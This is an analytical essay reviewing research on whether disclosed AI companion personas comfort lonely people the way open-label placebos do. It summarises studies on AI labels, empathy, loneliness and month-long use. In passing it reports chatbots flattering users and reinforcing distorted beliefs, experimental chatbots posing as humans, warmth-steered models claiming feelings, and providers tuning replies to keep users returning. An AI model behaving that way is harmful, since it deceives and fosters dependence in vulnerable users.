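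Most open-label trials include no such training. Their scripts are based on the assumption that a lifetime of taking medicine has already taught people to feel some relief from capsules out of a pharmacy bottle. Maya has no equivalent history as a medicine. But the man has spent decades being comforted by people who asked him questions and waited for the answers, and my guess is that a similar conversation might soothe him for that reason alone. Researchers could test this as the drug trials did, by alternating sessions with a counsellor and sessions with a persona, then checking whether the persona's sessions help more than they do for people who never saw the counsellor. Any learned comfort might also fade, as Pavlov's dogs eventually stopped salivating when no food came.

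### The ritual of taking something

Some researchers think the physical act of taking a pill matters. Opening the packet, putting the pill on the tongue and swallowing it may remind people of earlier times when doing so was the start of getting better. If they are right, a persona lacks an important ingredient of the placebo.

In *Reducing Emotional Distress with Open-Label Placebos*, Schienle and Kogler (2024) tested the idea with 183 women, who looked at neutral pictures and unpleasant ones, such as a car accident. Beforehand, one group took a placebo pill step by step, from opening the package to swallowing. A second group received a loose pill and swallowed it. A third heard that, logically, nobody needs to swallow a pill with nothing in it, and imagined having taken one. The fourth used cognitive reappraisal, a standard technique for changing a feeling by reinterpreting its cause, and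 told themselves that the scenes came from a film.

The imagined pill did as well as the real ones. The women rated how unpleasant the negative pictures made them feel on a scale from 0 to 100. The ratings were 38 with the step-by-step pill, 35 with the loose pill, 40 with the imagined pill and 30 with reappraisal. These differences could be due to chance, and blood pressure and pulse did not differ. The women who imagined a pill rated their treatment as more effective than the women who swallowed the loose pill rated theirs.

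The experiment had no untreated group, however, so it cannot show whether all four methods reduced distress equally or none of them did. Schienle and Kogler left out such a group because earlier studies had shown that open-label placebos work better than no treatment. That is a weak reason here, because the pictures hardly upset anyone and so left little distress for any treatment to relieve.

In *Imaginary pills and open-label placebos can reduce test anxiety* (Buergler, Sezer and colleagues, 2023), students with test anxiety took a placebo pill every day for three weeks, imagined taking one, or did neither. The real and imagined pills reduced anxiety about equally. In a brain-imaging study, an imagined placebo reduced disgust more than a swallowed one, in both self-reports and brain activity.

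On this evidence, a persona probably loses little by not involving a pill. An imagined pill still gives people an occasion to stop and notice how they feel, and so does a chat at the same time every evening. The instruction to take the pills faithfully is harder to copy, because a lonely man who feels obliged to talk to Maya every night may have less time for anyone else, while a patient who follows the instruction only takes some harmless capsules for three weeks.

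### A warm practitioner

Patients may also improve because somebody competent seems to care about them. *When Your Doctor “Gets It” and “Gets You”* describes an earlier trial by Kaptchuk and others of sham acupuncture in 262 people with irritable bowel syndrome. The needles only appeared to pierce the skin. Some practitioners kept conversation to a minimum, while others were "warm, empathetic, and confident", mentioned their experience with the treatment and paused for 20 seconds of thoughtful silence. Patients reported improving more with the warmer practitioners.

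These patients did not know that the acupuncture was a sham. Open-label trials provide less evidence about the effect of warmth, because in the best of them every patient receives it. In Kaptchuk's 2010 trial, both groups got the same attention, so kindness alone cannot explain why the placebo group did better, though it may explain some of the untreated group's 46-point improvement.

Maya can produce kind words at any hour. Blease (2025) argues in *Placebo, Nocebo, and Machine Learning* that AI systems could strengthen placebo effects because their fluent writing suggests competence and their replies are full of signs of empathy, but she says direct evidence is lacking. The same qualities could backfire if readers find the replies fawning and trust them less.

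Patients also have reason to draw conclusions from a practitioner's manner. They can take a doctor's thoughtful silence as a sign that the doctor is thinking about them, and a doctor's kindness as a sign that the doctor might notice if they got worse. If Maya went quiet for 20 seconds, the man would suspect a problem with his internet connection. A persona can therefore copy what a warm practitioner says more easily than it can give people good reason to draw the same conclusions.

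### Conversations are not inert

Unlike a sugar pill, Maya can also help through what it asks. The question about the man's sister might make him see that he has been waiting for her to ring when he could ring her.

Mahat-Shamir, Payes and Kagan (2026), in *Perceived Support Is Not Psychological Change*, describe how a chatbot could support someone through what they call structured mirroring. A user writes that her mother's decline is overwhelming her. The chatbot acknowledges how painful that sounds, says she seems both worried for her mother and afraid of what the decline means for herself, and asks which she wants to talk about. They think this can calm people and help them reflect, but is unlikely to change them deeply because the chatbot adds no independent point of view. They argue for this account but did not test it. They also acknowledge that chatbots modestly reduce symptoms of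 depression and anxiety, and that nobody has identified why, though expectation is one possible explanation.

Schienle and Kogler's experiment offers a hint that content matters. The women rated reappraisal as clearly more effective than any of the placebos, and more plausible. A chatbot, unlike a pill, can teach reappraisal. The version in the experiment would be little use to the man, because he could hardly think of his sister as a character in a film, but Maya could help him consider other reasons for her silence.

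Psychotherapy researchers have faced this difficulty for decades. Enck and Zipfel (2019), in *Placebo Effects in Psychotherapy*, point out that contact with a professional is part of the treatment in psychotherapy, whereas drug trials count it as a nonspecific effect to be separated from the drug's own. In *Is psychotherapy merely an open-label placebo?* Kara-Yakoubian (2024) summarises the psychologist Jens Gaab's proposal to call a treatment a placebo only if it is given deceptively. He regards an openly given placebo as a legitimate treatment like any other. By his definition, a disclosed persona would not be a placebo even if it worked entirely through expectation.

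Gaab's definition is useful in ethics but less so in design, because someone improving Maya needs to know whether to work on the introduction or the questions, whatever the resulting relief is called. The average benefit of open-label placebos, an SMD of 0.35, doesn't answer this either. Maya could do better than a pill because its replies have useful content, or worse because it involves no doctor or medical setting.

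#### An app with nothing in it

Digital treatments can be inert. In trials, mental health apps show smaller benefits when the comparison group also gets something to do on a phone than when it gets nothing. This suggests that using a phone may itself help a little, which researchers call a digital placebo effect.

Stalujanis, Neufeld and colleagues (2021), in *Induction of Efficacy Expectancies in an Ambulatory Smartphone-Based Digital Placebo Mental Health Intervention*, gave 132 healthy students 20 days of an app that had no useful content. On alternate days, they watched two minutes of plain green or listened to two minutes of a tone supposedly too soft to hear. Some were told at the start that green light and soft tones act on a part of the brain involved in unpleasant emotions. Others received a fake analysis of two selfies, which reported that their mood and stress had improved. A third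 group got both false messages and a fourth got neither.

Students in every group came to expect less improvement from the app. The overall median expectation score fell from 11 to 7 on a scale from 3 to 27. Expectations fell least among students who had received both messages and, oddly, among those who had received neither. Some students complained of monotony.

The trial cannot show whether an openly declared digital placebo relieves distress, because the students learned only at the end that the app was a sham, and Stalujanis and colleagues report what the students expected of it, not how they felt. The trial suggests that an encouraging introduction may not keep expectations up for long when the daily experience is dull. If Maya's first message gives the man a good reason to talk to it, three weeks of poor conversation may well undo the effect.

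### A treatment that answers back

A chatbot's replies depend on what the user types, so a user's expectations can change the treatment itself, whereas a pill is the same whatever the patient thinks of it. Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and colleagues (2023) found signs of this in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, when they varied what people heard about a chatbot before using it.

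MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* describes a study in which 310 people talked to an AI mental health companion for about half an hour and decided whether they would recommend it to a friend. The researchers told one group that the companion cared about their well-being, another that it had no motives, and the third that it was manipulative and would try to deceive them. Within each group, half the participants used a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early large language model, and half used a version of ELIZA.

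Of the people told that the chatbot was caring, 88% believed it, compared with 79% of those told it had no motives and 44% of those told it was manipulative. People who thought the chatbot cared also rated it as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective, especially if they were using GPT-3. Their messages and the chatbot's replies were more positive, and the difference grew as the conversation went on. Among people who thought it manipulative, the conversation became more negative.

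All the participants knew they were dealing with an AI, so what people hear about a disclosed persona can evidently change how they experience it. The experiment does not show a placebo effect, however. Patients in a placebo trial rate their symptoms, but these participants rated the chatbot, and nobody measured whether they felt better. Some comparisons also depend on what participants believed rather than what the researchers told them, and a pleasant conversation could have led someone to believe that the chatbot cared.

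The most effective introduction was also the least honest, because it told users that the program cared about them. To raise expectations truthfully, a designer would have to make claims about the conversation ("this may help you think") and not about the chatbot's feelings. The researchers suggested that lowering people's expectations might be better. David Shaw of Basel University, who was not involved in the study, told AFP that none of the participants seemed to have heard that "all chatbots bullshit" (Daily Sabah, *AI therapy*, 2023). He thought that might be the most accurate introduction.

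Because a persona adapts to its user, it carries risks that a sugar pill doesn't. Mahat-Shamir and colleagues warn that chatbots tend to agree with users, which can strengthen a distorted belief, and that relief from a chatbot can delay people from seeking better help. They also point to the companies' interests. Nobody was selling capsules to Kaptchuk's patients, and the trial ended after three weeks. A company that charges for Maya by the month earns more if the man keeps coming back, whether or not he is less lonely, and it can adjust Maya's replies to bring him back. The company's own explanation of why Maya helps would also serve as advertising.

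| | Open-label placebo | Disclosed persona |
|---|---|---|
| **Carries over, at least in part** | An explanation raises expectations | What people hear about a chatbot changes how they rate it and how they write to it |
| | Taking the pill is a regular ritual | An evening chat can be one too, and swallowing something seems unnecessary |
| | Staff are warm and seem competent | A persona can supply the words, but not a person who cares |
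| **Does not carry over** | The pill is inert | Replies can help or harm through their content |
| | The pill is the same for everyone | Replies change with what the user writes |
| | Patients have a lifetime's experience of medicine | A new persona has no such history |
| | Trial staff have no capsules to sell | The provider may profit from continued use |
| **Untested** | An explained pill relieves symptoms more than an unexplained one | Whether an honest explanation relieves distress more than a bare AI label |
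| | A placebo paired with a real drug can take on some of its effect | Whether conversation with a persona sets off comfort learned from people |
| | Relief can occur without useful content | How much relief would remain if a declared persona gave only stock replies |

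## Measuring what the AI label costs

Maya's question might comfort the man more if he believed that a person was asking about his sister. Researchers can measure how much telling him the truth reduces that comfort more easily than they can measure the effect of a doctor's warmth, because they can change the label on a message without changing its words.

### Two authors and two labels

In a typical experiment, participants describe something that upset them and read a reply. A person writes some of the replies and an AI writes the others. The researchers then tell each participant that a person wrote the reply or that an AI did, whatever the truth. This produces four groups:

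| | Participants hear that a person wrote it | Participants hear that an AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| **A person wrote it** | Human support | Human support passed off as AI |
| **An AI wrote it** | Undisclosed AI | Disclosed AI |

The gap between undisclosed and disclosed AI is the benefit lost through disclosure. To measure the remaining benefit, researchers have to compare disclosed AI with human support or with a fifth group that gets no support. Very few have included such a group.

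Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, tested all four combinations of actual author (human or AI) and label (human or AI). Participants described a complex situation they were dealing with, and Microsoft's Bing Chat wrote the AI replies. AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones, apparently because the AI kept to emotional support and didn't give too many practical suggestions. But people felt less heard when they thought an AI had written the reply.

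The AI label made recipients feel less heard, but the better writing in the AI replies roughly made up for it. Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) point out in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* that when all replies were truthfully labeled, recipients felt equally heard whether the reply came from an AI or a person.

### The cost in ratings of empathy

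*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on the label, nine studies with 6,282 people. An AI wrote the replies and only the label varied. People who thought a human had replied rated the reply as more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions.

Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeats the first experiment and reports the size of the original effect. The 725 original participants shared a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds while an AI or another participant supposedly wrote back, and then read an AI's reply. The AI label lowered ratings of empathy by 0.34 standard deviations and ratings of "positivity resonance", a sense of mutual warmth, energy and trust, by 0.43.

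Zhao, a doctoral student at Stanford, analysed 272 participants and used a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The label lowered empathy ratings by 0.47 standard deviations and positivity resonance by 0.37. The write-up gives two different sets of averages for empathy, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but the label clearly still lowered ratings with the newer model. In both sets, people who knew that an AI had replied rated its empathy above 8 out of 10 on average.

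The average benefit of open-label placebos was 0.35, but that figure compares people who got a treatment with people who mostly did not. Everyone in these experiments got a reply, so we can't subtract this 0.34 from the placebo figure and conclude that no benefit is left.

The experiments may also underestimate the benefit of fully believing that a human wrote the reply, because some participants doubt what they are told. Rubin and colleagues found that people who suspected an AI had helped write a "human" reply gave it lower ratings. Zhao found no clear sign of this but had far fewer participants.

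#### Rating advice meant for someone else

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, report little evidence that an AI label lowers people's ratings of advice. In their first experiment, 641 people rated advice for someone facing a break-up. People had written half of the advice and GPT-4 had written the other half. Participants were told that the author was human, that it was an AI, or nothing about the author. The AI's advice averaged 4.13 out of 5 for quality under the human label, 4.08 with no label and 3.91 under the AI label.

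The effect of the label on quality (p = 0.038) missed the strict significance threshold the researchers had set (p < 0.01). But the gap between the human and AI labels is about 0.23 standard deviations and is in the same direction as in the other experiments, so a small negative effect is a better reading than no effect. The researchers also excluded 288 people who could not recall their instructions, which left 268 people in the AI-label group, 218 in the human-label group and only 155 in the group without a label. If different sorts of people forgot different instructions, the groups were no longer comparable.

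These participants were not facing a break-up themselves, which may have made them care less who was writing. But trainee therapists did care, even though they were also judging support meant for others. *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which 84 graduate students in clinical psychology rated excerpts from therapy conversations. They preferred the AI's excerpts when they did not know the source, and again when the researchers falsely presented them as human. Once they learned the truth, they preferred the real therapists. People training for a profession have reasons to rank it above a machine, and by then these students also knew that the researchers had misled them.

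### Getting to know a fictional student

Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, measured feelings of closeness, an outcome nearer to a relationship. They used a method psychologists developed to make strangers feel close quickly, in which two people take turns answering increasingly personal questions. The study had 492 participants, all students at German universities, and 334 of them took part in the comparison of labels.

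Before the experiment, six students wrote some of the partner's answers in a laboratory. The researchers generated the rest by prompting PaLM 2, a Google model, to invent six students and answer as they would. Participants gave their own answers, read their partner's, and showed how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, which ranged from barely touching to almost completely overlapping.

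Closeness averaged 4.17 when participants thought their partner was human and 3.72 when they thought it was an AI, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. It rose during the exchange by about 1.2 points under the human label and 1.0 under the AI label. So more than half of the final gap was there before the personal questions began, when participants knew only the label and a few facts such as the partner's name and subject.

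Rough estimates from the published averages put undisclosed AI at 4.48, human support at 3.85 and disclosed AI at about 3.7. Yin and colleagues had found the same pattern with a different measure. The AI's answers worked better than the students', and the AI label removed that advantage without leaving disclosed AI clearly behind human support.

Participants also wrote less to a partner they thought was an AI, about 182 words compared with 198. Those who wrote more felt closer, and Kleinert and colleagues suggest that the label reduces people's motivation to engage. Writing less didn't affect the answers participants got, because those were prepared in advance. Maya's replies do depend on what the man writes, so if the label led him to write less, her replies could also get worse.

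The experiment is also an imperfect guide to disclosed personas because participants who were correctly told that their partner was an AI still read answers about the life of an invented student. Kleinert and colleagues found that the AI's answers contained more self-disclosure than the real students' answers, and that people felt closer to partners who disclosed more. Some of the closeness that participants felt despite the label may therefore have come from invented experiences, which an honest persona could not present as its own.

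### A listener that cannot judge

For some people, an AI label may be a relief. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six experiments with 3,341 employed US adults. In the first, 600 people imagined arriving late for work at a university bookshop and listened to a recording of their supervisor being rude to them. They then wrote about it to a coworker or an AI system, and either way heard the same recorded message of support.

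People who thought the message came from an AI worried less that the listener thought badly of them (by 0.44 standard deviations). They were also less anxious (0.57), less stressed (0.37) and in a less negative mood (0.28). A second experiment with 1,099 people added a stranger at a support hotline, to test whether the problem was having to face the coworker again. The AI label still did better than either human label, but the differences were smaller, at 0.34 for fear of judgement and 0.23 to 0.30 for the other measures.

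Disclosure helped here. Raveendhran and Foulk's explanation is that people expect AI systems to be less capable of judging them negatively. Participants in a pilot study rated the capacity to judge others negatively at 6.2 out of 7 for people and 3.8 for AI systems. Someone who has just been told off for being late might well prefer to tell a listener who won't wonder whether he deserved it.

This result is hard to reconcile with Rubin and colleagues' finding that the human label improved people's emotions. The difference may come from the bookshop story, which, unlike many upsetting experiences, involves a mistake that a coworker could hold against you. The bookshop was also imaginary, and people who only pretend to be in trouble may have less need to feel that somebody cares.

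In two further experiments, participants had live conversations with the same chatbot, built on GPT-4o, but half believed it was a trained hotline worker. Those who knew it was a chatbot were more likely to say that it exceeded their expectations of empathy (by 0.28 and 0.35 standard deviations). But in the first of these experiments, people rated AI systems' capacity for empathy at 2.8 out of 7, compared with 6.2 for humans. A chatbot's reply can exceed such low expectations and still seem less empathic than the same words from a person.

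In the second of these experiments, which the researchers had not preregistered, the AI label also made people rate the support as more effective (by 0.33). The researchers did not check whether participants believed that the support labeled as human came from a hotline worker. Anyone who suspected that a hotline was passing off a chatbot as trained staff would have had good reason to give it a low rating, so the AI label's advantage could partly reflect distrust of the hotline label.

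The remaining experiments compared a disclosed chatbot with real people. When 448 participants exchanged a single message with either the chatbot or a person, those who wrote to the chatbot feared judgement less (by 0.43), but their mood, anxiety and stress were no better. When 401 participants had longer conversations, they found the chatbot and the person about equally effective. Raveendhran and Foulk stress that people who feared judgement less also felt better. But if the chatbot reduced this fear without making people feel better, either the reduction was too small to matter or something else about the chatbot's support offset it. Fear of judgement was already low, at 1.4 with the chatbot and 1.7 with a person, on a scale that starts at 1.

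### Loneliness with and without the pose

Unlike the experiments described so far, the third study in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) included a group that got no support. In April 2023, the researchers asked people recruited online to spend 15 minutes talking to a declared chatbot, talking to a chatbot that posed as a human, talking to another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Participants rated their loneliness before and after.

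| How they spent 15 minutes | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Size of the fall (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | 0.25 |
| Chatbot posing as human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | 0.30 |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | 0.24 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | 0.11 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | −0.15 |

Loneliness fell by 0.25 standard deviations with the declared chatbot and by 0.30 with the one posing as human. These figures cannot establish that disclosing the chatbot is an AI barely reduces its benefit.

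From the group that talked to the posing chatbot, the researchers analysed only the 37% who believed it was human. Random assignment makes groups alike at the start, but that no longer holds once researchers drop members of only one group. In the table, the believers were already about nine points lonelier than the declared chatbot's users before the conversations began, so they had more room to improve and were more likely to do so through regression to the mean.

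The researchers also waited until after the conversation to ask participants whether they believed their partner was human. A good conversation probably made people more likely to decide that it was, so selecting believers may also have selected the best conversations. Participants who were meant to talk to a person but found no partner within a minute were sent to the chatbot posing as a person, so assignment to that group was not fully random.

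A fair estimate would compare everyone told that they would talk to a human with everyone told that they would talk to an AI, whatever they came to believe. This would measure the effect of telling people the lie rather than of their believing it, but the groups would be comparable. Even if selecting participants by belief introduced no bias, the groups are too small for a useful estimate. The published figures are compatible with the AI label making no difference or reducing the benefit by about 10 points, which is as much as loneliness fell with the chatbot that posed as a human.

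#### What remains with the label on

The same study is more useful for judging the benefit that remains, since that comparison doesn't involve the believers. Loneliness fell by 6.8 points with the declared chatbot and rose by 4.9 when participants had nothing to do. The difference of nearly 12 points is about 0.4 standard deviations and is unlikely to be due to chance.

However, "nothing" meant sitting alone for 15 minutes without a phone, a pet or anyone to talk to, which made people lonelier. Without Maya, the man would be more likely to spend the evening watching videos. The declared chatbot beat YouTube by less than four points, or about 0.13 standard deviations, and the difference could be due to chance. De Freitas and colleagues emphasise that loneliness fell significantly with the chatbot and not with YouTube, but this doesn't show a significant difference between the two.

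The study has other weaknesses. The researchers excluded 305 of the 601 people they recruited for failing comprehension checks, most of them over one confusingly worded question, although the results were similar with those people included. The chatbot also ran on text-davinci-003, a now very old variant of GPT-3. A current model would probably hold a better conversation and fool more than 37% of people, so the benefit and how much the label reduces it may both be different today.

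Here are the two comparisons for each set of experiments:

| | Same words, AI label instead of human label | Disclosed AI compared with something else |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | People felt less heard | As heard as with human support |
| Rubin and colleagues | Less empathic (0.34 in the first experiment) | No comparison, as an AI wrote every reply |
| Festor and colleagues | AI's advice slightly worse (0.23), not significant | Rated above human advice labelled as human (3.91 against 3.64) |
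| Kleinert and colleagues | Less close (about 0.25) | About as close as with human support |
| Raveendhran and Foulk | Less anxious (0.57 and 0.30) | No clear difference from real people in mood or effectiveness |
| De Freitas and colleagues | No fair comparison | Less lonely than after doing nothing, about the same as with another person |

The experiments had mixed results on how much the AI label reduces the benefit of support, but wherever they compared disclosed AI with human support, the AI did about as well or better. The human supporters were strangers who communicated in writing and mostly had no training, so the experiments didn't compare AI with someone like the man's sister, who has known him for years.

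### Sam and Chatbot D12

A small experiment by Gabriella Warren-Smith, Guy Laban and others suggests that comfort may not depend simply on believing in a human listener. Dolan (2025) reports in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* that 22 people each talked to two chatbots about topics such as work, health and social life. Both chatbots followed the same script, but the researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as Sam, a human research assistant.

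People wrote more to Sam, felt that they had disclosed more and found the conversation more comforting, but they rated D12 as slightly friendlier and used more emotional language with it. Most suspected that both were chatbots, and Laban concludes that the introduction itself made the difference rather than any belief that Sam was human.

This would fit the idea in the placebo rationale that the body can respond automatically. People may respond to somebody called Sam out of habit, without first deciding what Sam is. But a participant who was fairly sure that Sam was a chatbot, without knowing it, still had reason to be polite in case he was wrong, or might have played along with what the researchers seemed to want.

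Sam also differed from D12 both in having a human name and in supposedly being human. An honest designer can give an AI a human name but can't claim that it is human. Designers need an experiment that compares "Sam, an AI" with "Chatbot D12, an AI". If the name produced most of the comfort, Maya can keep that comfort and still tell the truth. If the claim to be human produced most of it, even among people who doubted the claim, honesty would reduce comfort in a way that asking people what they believe would not reveal.

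### Who loses least

The AI label lowers ratings of some kinds of reply more than others. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* describes an experiment in which Rubin and colleagues had an AI write replies that showed understanding, shared the person's feelings or expressed care. The label barely changed ratings of replies that showed understanding, but it lowered ratings of the other two kinds, which people seem unwilling to accept from a machine. Zhao's replication found a similar pattern, with a clear gap in ratings for shared feeling and care and a smaller, non-significant gap for understanding.

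The AI label would weaken Maya's support least when Maya shows that it has followed what happened at work, and most when it claims to feel hurt on the man's behalf. This suits an honest designer, because Maya should probably avoid that claim anyway.

People who fear judgement probably lose less from the AI label than others do, and may even gain from it. In one of the experiments by Raveendhran and Foulk, people who knew they were talking to a chatbot said they could express negative emotions more freely (by 0.39 standard deviations). However, the researchers did not measure beforehand how much each participant feared judgement in general, so it is plausible but untested that the most fearful people benefit most from the label.

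In an exploratory analysis, Kleinert and colleagues found that participants who cared more about the welfare of people and nature felt closer than other participants did to partners they thought were human, but no closer to partners they thought were AI. The AI label therefore reduced closeness more for these participants, though the result was only just significant. Festor and colleagues found that attitudes to AI had a modest influence on ratings but didn't change the overall pattern.

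The AI label seems to reduce people's willingness to choose AI replies more than it lowers their ratings of those replies. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose repeatedly between replies from a person and replies from an AI, all truthfully labelled. In four studies, participants preferred to hear from humans but rated the AI's replies as better and as making them feel more heard. They rated only the replies they had chosen, so the AI's ratings may be inflated because they came disproportionately from people who already liked it. Many people in the experiments by Rubin and colleagues likewise chose to wait for a human reply when they could have had an AI's at once. Some waited just for a person to read what they had written, without getting a reply.

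### One reply and a nightly habit

These experiments mostly measure reactions to a single reply or a short conversation. The man has talked to Maya every evening for months and has known all along that it is an AI. The label may matter less to him now than it did on the first night because he has grown used to it. It could also matter more if he looks back on what he confided and feels that nobody was there to hear it.

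Raveendhran and Foulk acknowledge that people may come to expect more of AI as they use it, and so be surprised by it less often. Their participants had mostly minor troubles and rated their feelings immediately afterwards, so the results are little evidence of how AI support affects prolonged loneliness. Only trials that follow people for weeks can show whether short-term relief leads to lasting improvement.

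The experiments also paid people to read the reply whatever its label. At home, someone who dislikes confiding in a machine can close the app, so the people who stay are likely to be those whom the label bothers least. Averages from paid strangers may therefore overstate how much the label reduces the man's comfort, since he stayed, and a survey of Maya's regular users would miss the comfort lost by people who left. A trial would need to follow everyone who saw Maya's first message, including those who never answered it.

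## Checking whether the benefit lasts

If the man's relief wears off by the next evening, he could talk to Maya all winter without becoming any less lonely. If a little relief stays with him each time, his loneliness should fall from week to week. Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities using only ratings taken straight after a conversation. They also have to ask people how they feel before the next conversation, and follow similar people who have no conversations.

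### One week

De Freitas and colleagues did both in another study. For seven days, 314 people spent 15 minutes a day talking to Jessie, a declared AI companion built on GPT-4 that remembered earlier conversations. They rated their loneliness before and after each session. Another 362 people rated their loneliness once a day without talking to Jessie.

On average, loneliness fell from 36.6 before a session to 30.7 after it (0.20 standard deviations). The drop was largest on the first day and roughly constant over the other six, so Jessie's effect did not wear off within the week.

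The effect also did not build up. Loneliness fell by about 0.9 points a day among Jessie's users and by 1.4 points a day among people who only filled in the questionnaire, perhaps because a daily question about loneliness feels like someone checking on you. Before their sessions, Jessie's users were about as lonely as the control group, with both scoring in the mid-30s, so any relief from a session seems to have gone by the next day.

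The relief probably depended on what Jessie wrote. In a separate one-session experiment with 1,381 people, Jessie lowered loneliness by 8.7 points and a formal AI assistant lowered it by 2.1. A chatbot that would only help with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion did not lower it. This chatbot is close to a digital placebo without a rationale, although 15 minutes with a program that keeps refusing to chat may have a negative effect of its own.

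### Four weeks at five strengths

Kirk and colleagues ran the most informative trial of longer use. They recruited 2,028 adults who matched the UK census in age, gender and race, and asked them to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The groups differed mainly in how hard the AI tried to form a relationship.

The researchers controlled this with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity while it wrote. They trained the vector on thousands of pairs of replies, in which one reply sought a relationship and the other avoided one. Adding the vector to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, made the model warmer and more willing to claim feelings and experiences. Subtracting it made the model colder and more formal. The trial tested full and half strength in each direction, as well as no steering. Steering was harder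 than instructing the model to be friendly, but users can undo an instruction by asking for a different manner, while the steered model kept its manner when asked to change it.

Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to discuss emotional topics or UK policy, and gave half of them an AI that remembered earlier conversations. All participants knew they were talking to an AI, because the questionnaires asked them about "the AI". The trial therefore shows how different personas affect people who know the persona is artificial, but not what effect the AI label itself has.

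| Outcome | Relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding AI |
|---|---|
| Found the AI engaging | +7.4 points out of 100 |
| Found the AI helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 |
| Felt understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Felt sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Saw the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Expected to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
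| Believed that AI is conscious and has feelings | +4.9 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

The pleasant effects shrank with repetition. In the first session, people found relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because people had come to like the relationship-seeking models less and the relationship-avoiding ones more. The improvement in mood also faded over the month. The effect on belief in AI consciousness, which is more a matter of honesty than of health, grew instead, from nothing measurable after a single conversation to a measurable change after a month.

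Participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social ties before and after the month. The confidence interval for the effect on emotional health runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which almost rules out even a small effect. But both groups spent the month talking to an AI, so this comparison tests only the effect of warmth and can't show whether talking to an AI affects emotional health.

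To see what a month with any AI does, Kirk and colleagues ran a parallel study in which 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered the same questionnaires a month later. People who had emotional conversations for the month were in no better emotional health than those who had only one conversation (a difference of 0.01, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.07). People who debated policy for the month did slightly better, by 0.09, but that figure is almost at the bottom of the published interval of 0.08 to 0.25, so one of the numbers may be a misprint.

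The researchers did not assign people to the two studies at random, so these comparisons are weaker than those within the main trial. The main trial did assign topics at random, and emotional conversations left people in slightly worse emotional health than policy debates did (by 0.06). Confiding in a chatbot may simply have been a less useful way to spend the time than debating policy.

### Wanting it more and liking it less

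Research on addiction distinguishes liking something from wanting it, because people can go on craving a drug they no longer enjoy. Kirk and colleagues looked for the same split. They measured wanting by how sad people felt each week that their conversations were over, and liking by how likeable and engaging they found the AI.

Over the month, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. This pattern was more common among people who used relationship-seeking models, with about one extra case for every 23 users. Among people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking model, there was one extra case for every 11 users, compared with people who debated policy with a relationship-avoiding model.

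"Dependence" is a strong word for this. The main classification counts any rise in sadness and any fall in liking, however small. Sadness also rose in every group, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. People can be sad to lose something they enjoyed without being dependent on it. The trial can't separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery, because the steering that made the model seek relationships also made it much more likely to agree with users.

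The study also produced some behavioural evidence. At the end, the researchers told participants they would shut the AI down, and let them either leave at once or stay, without extra pay, to say goodbye. After a month of conversations, 44% stayed, and the odds of staying were about twice as high as after a single conversation. But people were not significantly more likely overall to say goodbye to relationship-seeking models than to relationship-avoiding ones, so habit or good manners may explain much of this.

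Attachment peaked at the half dose of warmth, and the full dose put some people off. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28 on a scale where the half dose is 0.5. By that estimate, ordinary assistants were already over halfway to the strength that produced the most attachment.

### ChatGPT for 28 days

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

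By the end of the trial, participants were very slightly less lonely than at the start, and also socialised very slightly less. Everyone in it had used ChatGPT, so it can't show that ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

The finding that drew the most attention was that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it. But the researchers did not assign how much time people spent with it, and *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy* (Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues, 2025) argues that loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

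They imagine a heavy user called Jonny, whose loneliness score falls from 32 to 22 during the month. That is a large improvement, but he is still lonelier than most, so they say the analysis would link his heavy use to his high final score. The example doesn't work, because Fang and colleagues adjusted for loneliness at the start. Jonny finished less lonely than his starting score predicts, so his heavy use would count in ChatGPT's favour.

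The broader objection still applies, because something that happens after the first day could increase both loneliness and chatbot use. If Jonny's girlfriend had left him in the second week, he would probably have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more, and adjusting for his loneliness on the first day would not remove that link between loneliness and use.

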